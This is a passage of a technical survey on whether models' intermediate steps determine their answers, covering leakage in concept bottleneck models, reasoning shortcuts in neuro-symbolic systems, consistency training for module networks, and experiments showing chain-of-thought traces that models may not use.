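### What concept bottleneck models reveal about leakage

Subramanian and colleagues did not test for leakage, but other researchers have studied it closely in a simpler design. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" for a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the answer from those values alone. Labels train the concepts with the same kind of loss as the boxes. The second stage receives nothing else, so the basic design has no bypass, and any surplus information must come through the concept values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept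 Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the surplus as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts and ĉ is the set of their predicted probabilities. H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The formula therefore gives the amount by which the probabilities reduce that uncertainty for someone who already has the yes-or-no values.

Leakage can occur even if the answer loss is never used to train the concept network. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the true labels are useless for deciding whether a digit is odd or even. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one to make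 that decision from the two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could beat guessing because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and such small differences help to separate odd digits from even ones.

Training both stages together favours concept values that leak information beyond their labels. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the labels covered only the first two. Those two have different signs half the time, leaving the third to decide the answer, so a network given only their true labels can't exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90% when the weight on the concept loss was low. Its AUC (0.5 is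 chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true labels. Either of its two concept values could predict the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75.

Adding an unlabelled value to the bottleneck did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably pick up the missing number. Decorrelating the values also failed, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. Even yes-or-no values can carry unintended information when there are many of them. The researchers defined 100 meaningless concepts by random cuts through the space of images. A network could tell odd digits from even ones with 78.3% accuracy from the concepts' yes-or-no values and 92.4% from their probabilities.

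Leakage tends to go unnoticed because it doesn't lower answer accuracy (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025). *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared models on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. "Soft" models pass on probabilities, and "hard" models pass on yes-or-no values. λ is the weight on the concept loss, and a photograph counts as correct for concepts only if all 112 are right.

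| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained jointly, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, trained jointly, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, trained jointly, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

At λ = 0.01, the model almost never gets all the concepts right, yet it identifies the species about as well as any of the others. Havasi and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. This improved the hard models' answers but quickly made those of the jointly trained soft models worse. They illustrate the cause with a network that gives "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and does the reverse for dogs. Setting both to 1 is correct for either animal, but it removes the only information that distinguishes them. In this case, the answer depended on the concept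 values but not on their intended meanings.

Hard values lose some accuracy, which Havasi and colleagues largely recover by predicting the concepts one after another. Each prediction uses the earlier ones, so the model can learn that fur and scales exclude each other. When the list of concepts is incomplete, they add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables. This channel lets information bypass the named concepts, but users can switch it off, and the researchers can estimate how much of the relevant information the named concepts cover. Both additions slow training. On a set of hospital records, one pass through the data took 27 seconds for the plain hard model, 173 seconds with sequential prediction and 309 seconds with both additions.

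This remedy is hard to apply to module networks. Rounding an output to 0 or 1 blocks the gradient, so the answer loss can no longer train the earlier modules in the usual way. Hard bottleneck models avoid the problem by training the second stage on the true concepts. A module network would need the correct output of every step to do the same, but Subramanian and colleagues had training labels for only two kinds of module on NLVR2. Rounding also discards the uncertainty in soft values, and preserving it is a goal of *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022).

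Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, questions whether developers should try to eliminate leakage. He argues that the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the species. A model with 500 unlabelled values alongside the 22 concepts identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937. He counts such side channels as leakage, though in the terms used here they are a bypass.

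To keep the larger model from ignoring its concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second answer loss:

−log P(y | all concepts set to their true values)

The unlabelled values stay as they are, so the model learns to combine them with correct concepts. With this loss, correcting the concepts improved the answers. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the most weight for a species were the same as in the model with little leakage, compared with 2.0 without the loss.

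This is good evidence that the answers depend on the concepts, but the concepts don't fully explain the answers. Much of the larger model's 26-point advantage comes from unnamed values that the concept scores don't reveal. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate. Accepting leakage is reasonable for a user who mainly wants good answers and a way to correct them, but it is less satisfactory for someone who reads the concepts to find out what decided the answer.

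### Selecting the right evidence without connecting it

Labels on evidence leave a similar gap in systems that answer questions from several texts. HotpotQA contains 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and most of the questions are meant to require facts from two paragraphs. Its annotators marked the sentences that support each answer, and developers can use these marks for training and scoring.

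Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, asked a system in which year Guns N' Roses promoted a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. They also asked it the two halves of the question separately. The system gave the right year for the full question and for the half about the year, but it named *True Lies* as the film. It may have found the year just by looking near the words "Guns N' Roses".

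Tang and colleagues tested three systems on 1,000 questions for which people had checked both halves. Among the questions a system answered correctly, it got at least one half wrong 50% to 60% of the time, or 38% to 49% under a more lenient standard for matching answers. Some of these failures may only reflect unfamiliar wording. The most informative cases are those like the Schwarzenegger question, where the system answers the first half incorrectly and the second half correctly. These make up about three in ten of the correctly answered questions under the strict standard.

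Even when a system selects both supporting sentences, it may not have connected them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, give the example of a question about the country that became independent in the year the Cold War started. One supporting sentence dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another reports India's independence in the same year. A system can select the only sentence that mentions the Cold War and, separately, the only one that mentions a country becoming independent. Both sentences match the labels and "India" is correct, but the system never compared the years. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, and they test for it as follows when a question has two supporting sentences:

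1. Remove the first supporting sentence from the text. Record the system's answer, its confidence and the sentences it selects.
2. Restore that sentence, remove the second one and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and pool the selected sentences.

If the combined result is correct, the system can succeed without seeing both sentences together. XLNet, a large language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA answers, but only 17.5 of those points came from questions where it needed the sentences together. A much simpler recurrent network did about as well on that part. Like deleting parts of a chain of thought, the test shows only what a system doesn't need. The result is also partly due to the questions. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) cites an earlier finding that only 27% of them required connecting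 several pieces of evidence.

More labels on individual sentences would not help, because the sentences are already correct. Trivedi and colleagues instead add versions of each text that lack some of the supporting sentences, and give credit only if the system also recognises that these versions are insufficient. Without the sentence about the Cold War, a system that matches topics might select one about a war that began in 1950 and still answer "India". It has to compare 1950 with 1947 to notice that something is missing. Training and testing on the expanded dataset reduced the answer score that systems could reach through disconnected reasoning by 19 points.

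## Why several sets of intermediate values can fit the same answers

Even without a bypass or leakage, a network can compute the right answer from the wrong intermediate values. Suppose a picture has five candidate regions, three of them show dogs, and the training data give only the number of dogs. Any three regions produce the right count, and there are ten ways to choose them. If someone labels one of the dogs, the network must pick two more regions from the other four, which leaves six ways. If someone also labels a region that isn't a dog, three ways remain, and only one of them is correct.

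A module applies the same weights to every picture, so it can't choose regions by a different rule for each one. Marking the three largest regions would give the right count for this picture but the wrong one for a picture with two dogs. Each additional training example therefore rules out some wrong ways of choosing regions, but some may remain even after all the examples. If the training photographs all come from dog shows, where each dog has its own handler, a module that marks the handlers would still count the dogs correctly every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the wrong intermediate values give the right answer on all the training data.

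### How to count the shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses shortcuts in systems where a neural network reads a list of concepts from the input and a fixed logical rule turns them into an answer. In one example, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, and training on more pictures of the same kind won't correct the error, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, since the ambulance could then fail to stop for a pedestrian.

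The car's decision depends on the reported red light. An intervention test that switched this value off would change the decision to "go". This would confirm the dependence but wouldn't reveal that the value was wrong. A shortcut is therefore a different failure from a bypass, because the model uses the stated step, even though the step doesn't mean what its name suggests.

To define a shortcut exactly, let g be the list of true concepts in an input and β the fixed rule that gives the answer. Marconato and colleagues assume that the input determines g and that g determines a single answer. A map α describes the network's reading by giving the list of concepts it reports for each true list. The map is a reasoning shortcut if α(g) differs from g for at least one g and

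β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is then

Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1

The sum runs over all the maps the network can learn. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct map from the count.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, work through a case with two bits, where the answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The lists 00 and 11 both give 0, while 01 and 10 both give 1. A map fits the answers if it sends each list to either of the two with the same answer. That leaves two choices for each of four lists, or 2⁴ = 16 maps out of a possible 256, and 15 of the 16 are shortcuts. One of them is

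00 → 00, 01 → 01, 10 → 01, 11 → 00

This network always outputs 0 for the first bit and the answer for the second. These values are supposed to describe the input but only restate the answer, yet the rule computes the right result from them every time. The training data already contain all four combinations of the two bits, so collecting more wouldn't help.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, which Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive for training data that cover every combination. If S_y is the set of concept lists that lead to answer y, the number of maps that fit is

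Π_y |S_y|^|S_y|

The answers determine a single map from inputs to lists of intermediate values only if each answer can come from just one list. For the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), each answer can come from four lists. With four inputs for each answer, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit.

These formulas count the maps that replace each list with one definite list. A network may also divide its probability among several lists. When the rule combines probabilities in the standard way and the assumptions above hold, such mixtures can be shortcuts only if definite shortcuts also exist.

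The count doesn't measure how often training ends in a shortcut. To measure that, the larger 2023 study trained three kinds of predictor on three-bit parity, using all eight combinations of bits, and kept 30 networks of each kind that fitted the answers almost perfectly. All 90 had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the data, between 83% and 100% of the networks had learned one.

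When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. A single network that reads one bit at a time can implement far fewer maps. It can still swap 0s and 1s, which preserves the answer for two bits, but with three bits the swap turns an odd number of 1s into an even number. The `find` module is similarly restricted because it scores every box with the same weights, although the descriptions it receives already mix information from the other boxes and the sentence.

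### What labels and further answers rule out

Labeling a concept adds the requirement that the network report it correctly. For three-bit parity, the effect depends heavily on where the labels go. The table assumes that the network reads the whole list at once and that the training data contain all eight combinations.

| Supervision in addition to the answers | Maps that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
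| All three bits, for four of the eight combinations | 256 |
| All three bits, for seven combinations | 4 |
| All three bits, for all eight combinations | 1 |
| First bit only, for all eight combinations | 256 |
| First two bits, for all eight combinations | 1 |

Partial labels can be enough if the answers determine the unlabelled values. Labelling the first two bits of all eight combinations takes 16 labels and leaves no shortcut, because the answer then determines the third bit. Labelling all three bits of only seven combinations takes 21 labels and still leaves three shortcuts, because the network may report any of the four lists with the right parity for the eighth combination, only one of which is correct.

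In the shorter 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues conclude that the amount of labelling needed to rule out all shortcuts grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations, which doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. This is a worst case because it assumes the network is free to treat each combination as a separate problem. A network that reads objects one at a time can apply what it learns from a label in one combination to others.

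They also consider training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts. This forces it to give different inputs different lists, so it could no longer give 10 and 01 the same one. For three-bit parity, this cuts the number of maps from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. The remaining wrong maps shuffle the lists within each parity without merging any, so reconstruction can't rule them out.

Sometimes a few more answers do as much as labels. In an example from the 2026 introduction, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and one network reads each image separately. The training set contains only two sums:

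4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5

A network that reads the images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 still gets the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes every such shortcut without a label on any digit. The network can get 5 + 5 = 10 right only by reading 5 as 5. Then 4 + 5 = 9 determines how it must read the 4, 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines the 2.

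The mix of examples matters as well as their number. In one experiment, the larger 2023 study used 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The networks processed each digit separately, but they could still label even digits as odd ones, and odd digits as even ones, and get every sum right. With no measures to prevent this, the three kinds of predictor scored between 85 and 99 F1 on the sums and at most 0.3 on the digits.

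A second task that uses the same concepts can also narrow the choice, because the concepts have to satisfy both rules. Marconato and colleagues return to the two sums in the 2026 introduction and ask the network for the product of each pair as well. The products exclude reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, since 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. But exchanging 4 and 5 leaves both their sum (9) and their product (20) unchanged, so the paper's claim that only the correct reading fits isn't quite right. Asking whether the first digit is larger than the second, instead of asking for the product, is less useful here, because the network can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 and still give every answer correctly.

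In experiments on a small set of digit pairs, the three predictors scored 0 F1 on the digits when they learned only sums, 38 to 78 when they learned only products, and at least 98 when they learned both.

Concept labels had more mixed effects on real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Adding labels raised the F1 score of a predictor called DeepProbLog from 39.4 to 60.5 on the concepts but lowered it from 71.4 to 68.2 on the actions. The network had therefore predicted actions slightly better from wrong concept values than from its best attempt at the right ones. Some of the labels were also poor. In many scenes, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the network still gave the same list of concept values to different scenes of this kind.

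### When the network also learns the rules

So far the rule that turns concepts into answers has been fixed and correct. This is true of `find-max-num`, which uses a set formula, but most modules learn their operation from data, so even a complete set of correct concepts doesn't guarantee a correct rule.

Take the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. Marconato and colleagues describe a training set with pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits and pairs in which an odd digit comes before an even one, but no pairs in the opposite order. Write 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and suppose the network reads both correctly. It could learn to subtract the second value from the first:

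- even, even: 0 − 0 = 0, correct
- odd, odd: 1 − 1 = 0, correct
- odd, even: 1 − 0 = 1, correct
- even, odd: 0 − 1 = −1, wrong

The missing pair would expose this rule, because subtraction gives the wrong answer there. Labelling both digits in every training pair wouldn't help, since those digits are already right.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks that learn both the concepts and the rule. The paper derives conditions under which training recovers both. In its experiments, existing methods often fail to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. There can be far more possible shortcuts than with a fixed rule, because an error in the concepts can cancel an error in the rule. Some of these solutions are harmless. If a network swaps the names of two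 concepts and its rule swaps them too, renaming the concepts restores the intended meaning.

Even with labels on `find`, a module network's learned `count` would still need training examples that distinguish counting from other operations, such as pictures in which the correct boxes are the same size but differ in number.

### Requiring consistent outputs from related questions

Questions about the same passage often share part of their program. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both begin with `find[field goal]`, so that step should give the same output for both. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) turns this requirement into a training loss for the DROP network that Gupta, Lin and colleagues built in 2019. The loss doesn't require anyone to supply the correct output for the shared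 step.

The two outputs can differ because the vectors for "field goal" also reflect the rest of the question. In questions about the longest field goal, the network tended to select only that one in `find`, but counting questions need the full list.

If pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities that the shared step assigns to the words of the passage for questions i and j, the added loss is

KL[pᵢ ‖ pⱼ] + KL[pⱼ ‖ pᵢ], where KL[p ‖ q] = Σₖ p(k) log( p(k) / q(k) )

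KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It isn't symmetric, so the researchers add both directions to treat the two outputs equally. Suppose a passage has three field goals, each treated as a single word. The output for the counting question gives them equal probability, while the output for the question about the longest gives that one 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. The loss is then about 3.0. It falls to zero if both outputs give the three equal probability, but also if both put all their probability on the longest, so outputs that agree aren't necessarily correct.

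The paired question doesn't need an answer either, which makes new pairs cheap. Gupta and colleagues obtained them in three ways:

- They searched the training data for questions about the same passage that look for the same event, and found 7,018 pairs.
- They used templates to write new questions such as "What were the field goals?", or to turn "largest" into "smallest", for 10,882 of the 18,299 training questions.
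- They had a language model write questions about numbers and dates in the passages that weren't about football, which gave partners to another 2,079 questions.

Answer F1 on the test questions rose from 70.3 to 71.0 with pairs from the existing data, to 71.2 with generated questions and to 72.3 with templates. With all three together it reached 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of MTMSN, the competing model without modules.

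The module outputs improved much more. Their overall error, measured against the annotated spans, fell from 46.3 to 13.0. The error of `find` fell from 14.3 to 4.4, that of `filter` from 21.0 to 5.7, and the average for `find-num` and `find-date` from 30.6 to 8.3. Only `project`, which looks up a detail such as who kicked a goal, got slightly worse, from 0.9 to 1.4.

These errors are not comparable with those in the 2020 paper by Subramanian and colleagues, where the network had an error of 11.2 without output labels and 6.5 with them. The 2021 network was trained on a different selection of DROP questions. The two papers also seem to combine the modules' errors differently. In 2021 the overall error is larger than that of any module listed, so it can't be their average, whereas in 2020 it lay within their range. Only comparisons within each paper are informative, so the difference between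 13.0 and 6.5 does not show that labels work better than pairs.

Gupta and colleagues also tested questions whose programs took forms that never occurred in training. One set required addition or subtraction in more complex programs than the training data contained, such as one that finds the difference between the highest and lowest amounts of arsenic. The other required a maximum or minimum after a `filter` step, as in "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?" The scores are answer F1.

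| Network | New arithmetic programs | New filter programs |
|---|---|---|
| MTMSN, no modules | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| Modules, no pairs | 29.5 | 55.6 |
| Modules, with pairs | 47.2 | 62.3 |
| Modules, no pairs, correct programs supplied | 42.1 | 59.7 |
| Modules, with pairs, correct programs supplied | 54.7 | 71.5 |

The pairs improved the scores by 7 to 18 points in every comparison. When the correct programs are supplied, the parser can't account for the gain, so it must come from how the modules execute them. As with the labels on DROP, this suggests that the answers depend on the improved outputs, but no one tested this by changing an output. The test sets are small, and when the network has to predict its own programs, its advantage over MTMSN could be noise.

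An experiment limited to questions about maxima, minima and counts shows when consistency fails. In this table, higher answer F1 and lower error are better.

| Question types with constructed pairs | F1, maximum and minimum | F1, counting | Error of module outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Maximum and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
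| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairs for maximum and counting questions barely reduced the error. Gupta and colleagues explain that the network could satisfy the loss by selecting the longest goal for both the original question and the constructed question, "What were the field goals?" The constructed question has no answer that would penalise this shortcut. The counting answers should penalise it, but a network can also fit those by memorising the training data.

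Adding minimum questions prevents that shortcut. If the output of "What were the field goals?" must agree with the questions about both the longest and shortest goals, it has to include both goals. However, a list containing only those two goals would still satisfy the maximum and minimum questions. Only the counting questions depend on the goals in between, and their F1 rose to 58.8 once all three types had pairs.

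## Training language models to imitate labelled reasoning steps

Developers often teach a language model to write reasoning steps by training it to reproduce worked examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Each example has a question x, labelled steps z and an answer y. The steps can come from a person, a larger model or an ordinary computer program. The model predicts the steps and then the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss is

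−log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

The part before the second minus sign is the step term, which shrinks as the labelled steps become more probable. The rest is the answer term, which shrinks as the correct answer becomes more probable given the question and those steps.

### Why the loss permits unused steps

Suppose that the question determines the answer, so that y = F(x) for some rule F, and that the model can compute F directly. It can then minimise the two terms separately:

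- For the step term, it writes each chain as often as that chain occurs in the training data for the question.
- For the answer term, it gives F(x) a probability of 1, whatever the steps contain. The term is then −log 1 = 0.

In Wang and colleagues' modular arithmetic task, the skip-step model reaches the lowest possible loss without ever using its steps to answer. Stepwise reasoning can reach the same minimum. Putting more weight on the loss's step term may make the steps more accurate, but it doesn't favour either kind of reasoning.

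Many chains of thought end with a line that states the answer. A model can bring the answer term to zero by copying that line, in which case its answer depends on the last step but perhaps not on earlier ones. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) measured how strongly this line affects the result. A model with 3 billion parameters was right 95% of the time when corrupted reasoning ended in the correct answer, but only 40% of the time when correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer. A test that corrupts the steps but leaves the answer line unchanged may therefore measure little more than copying.

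A module network is meant to prevent the model from computing the answer directly from the input. If the later modules receive only earlier outputs, the answer term becomes −log p(y | z), and a network that ignores z can only guess the most common answers. The Layer-count module and the context-carrying word vectors weakened this restriction, and language models don't have it at all.

Training without labelled steps doesn't close the direct route either. Phan (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, avoids the expense of written rationales by maximising the total probability of the correct answer over all the chains the model might write:

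−log Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

If the answer doesn't depend on the steps, p(y | x, z) is the same for every chain z and the sum reduces to p(y | x). The model can again reach the lowest loss without using the steps it writes.

All of this assumes that the model can compute F directly, which it often can't. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before predicting the next token, but later tokens can build on intermediate results it has written down. Suppose a model that ignores the steps can give the correct answer a probability of only 0.2. The answer term of its loss is then −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6, while a model that uses the steps could get close to zero. Training therefore favours using the steps, and the advantage grows as F gets harder to compute directly.

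*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) offers some evidence that training a model to imitate reasoning steps can make its answers depend more on the steps it writes. The paper separates the question's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. The effect through the chain was larger in models trained on instructions or chains of thought, such as Flan-T5, than in models trained only to predict ordinary text. But these models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

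### Checking search traces in mazes

Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to check automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The labelled steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has dealt with, and it ranks each cell n by

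f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A* closes the open cell with the lowest f, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list and repeats this until it closes the goal. The trace records every addition and closure with the cell's coordinates and costs.

A program replays each trace the model writes. It rejects the trace if an operation enters a wall, reaches a cell that isn't adjacent or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects traces that never close the goal or that lead to a path other than the model's answer. Any legal path to the goal counts as a correct answer.

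One model, trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of its correct paths had valid traces. Another, trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths had valid traces. Validity fell further on harder problems. A third model was trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces of up to 3,500 tokens. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths had valid traces.

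In 8.2% of the responses from the model trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes, the trace followed the rules of A* but the model then gave a different path. It may have miscopied the path or found it some other way, but either way the trace didn't fully determine the answer. The reverse case, a correct path after an invalid trace, is weaker evidence. It doesn't prove that the model didn't use the trace, since one bad entry in a long log may not affect the path.

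### Training on another maze's trace

Valmeekam and colleagues next shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path but came with the search trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved. The caves are open spaces carved out by a random walk, and neither training set contained any.

| Training mazes | Training trace | Same type of maze | Caves |
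|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| No loops | From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Scattered walls | From another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on mismatched traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces and far better than the model trained without traces. A second training run on scattered walls, with different starting weights, produced the same ranking.

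Because traces were paired with mazes at random, a trace contained no information about the maze the model had to solve. The answer term of the loss is therefore lowest when the model's answer does not depend on the trace's content. Whatever the traces contributed, their steps did not supply the maze's solution.

The irrelevant traces may have helped during training, since predicting A* logs could teach a model which coordinates are adjacent. They may also have helped at test time by giving the model thousands of extra tokens in which to process the maze internally. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters. In a smaller experiment, accuracy dipped when they mismatched some of the traces and recovered when they mismatched them all. They don't report replacing the trained model's trace with a different irrelevant one, or with dots, just before it answers, which is the test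 that would best distinguish these explanations.

They continued training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each problem and scores them against one another. The reward depended on the answer, not the trace. For the model trained on correct traces with scattered walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Validity stayed at about 98% in the loop-free version, so the decline isn't inevitable, although nothing in the reward prevents it.

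### Computation behind filler tokens

The idea that extra tokens can support computation they don't describe predates these experiments. An early study, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), replaced written steps with filler tokens such as repeated dots.

Dots can't replace every chain of reasoning, though. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers a simplified transformer that has to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The chain needs to grow only in proportion to the string's length if the model writes out its steps, but faster than any polynomial if it writes dots. Dots give the model more computation, but they don't let it write down a result and use it in later steps.

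Evidence from large models is mixed. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that fillers between the question and the answer improved several open-weight models. Qwen 3 480B improved only from 43% to 47% on a task about the positions of letters, and did not improve on addition. *Think Fast* (2026) found that fillers had practically no effect on frontier models across a set of benchmarks, although repeating the question helped some of them a little. Hidden computation may therefore explain the maze results, but this is unproven.

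### Mismatched and scrambled traces in word problems

A follow-up by a team including two of the maze study's researchers reached a different result. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school word problems. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check every step. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

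The training problems needed up to 15 operations. Some models trained on traces with the tokens of the opening sentences shuffled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
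| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

In the first column, training without any trace gave better results than training on mismatched traces, so the high accuracy with mismatched traces doesn't show that they helped. Most short problems don't need written steps, and the model solved them while writing an unrelated trace. At 15 operations, the model mostly failed without a trace, and correct traces raised accuracy from 24.7% to 98.8%. The loss should produce this result in a model that can't compute the answer from the question alone.

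No trace from the models trained on scrambled traces passed the check, so Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can be useful without being valid. However, the check rejects a whole trace if any part of it is unreadable. In their five-sentence example, scrambling the first 30% garbles two sentences and leaves the other three intact, including their arithmetic. The models may well have used the ordinary meaning of the intact sentences.

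Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. The share of its correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were readable and had no arithmetic errors but didn't fit the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. A reader would have to compare these traces with the problem to notice the mismatch.

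### Wrong steps in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar comparison on pretrained models that answer questions about a text. Each trace contains the question's type and the fact answering it. For the incorrect traces, they chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

In one example, a man worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966, and the question is who else employed him at the time. A model trained on incorrect traces gave his work for a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the fact needed to answer. It then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. That answer doesn't follow from the stated fact, so the model must have taken it from the text in some other way.

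The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training. CoTemp has questions about overlapping periods of time, MARCO has real search queries, and bAbI has simple reasoning puzzles.

| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct trace | Incorrect trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
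| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, so the content of the traces matters somewhat. But it beat training without traces only on MARCO, and for Llama by just 0.3 points. Elsewhere the models could do without the steps, and in that situation the loss does little to make them use the steps. On bAbI, the models trained on correct traces answered 94.4% of the questions correctly but named the right facts for only 24.7%. At least 69% of their responses therefore combined a right answer with wrong or incomplete facts.

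Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, but if this is a percentage of all the problems, a model that rarely writes a correct trace will score low even if its correct traces always lead to correct answers. They also tested whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy were related in models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant relation and concluded that the two are independent, but a non-significant result doesn't establish independence. These models had also learned from examples in which the answer never followed from the trace, so their behaviour tells us little about models trained on correct traces.

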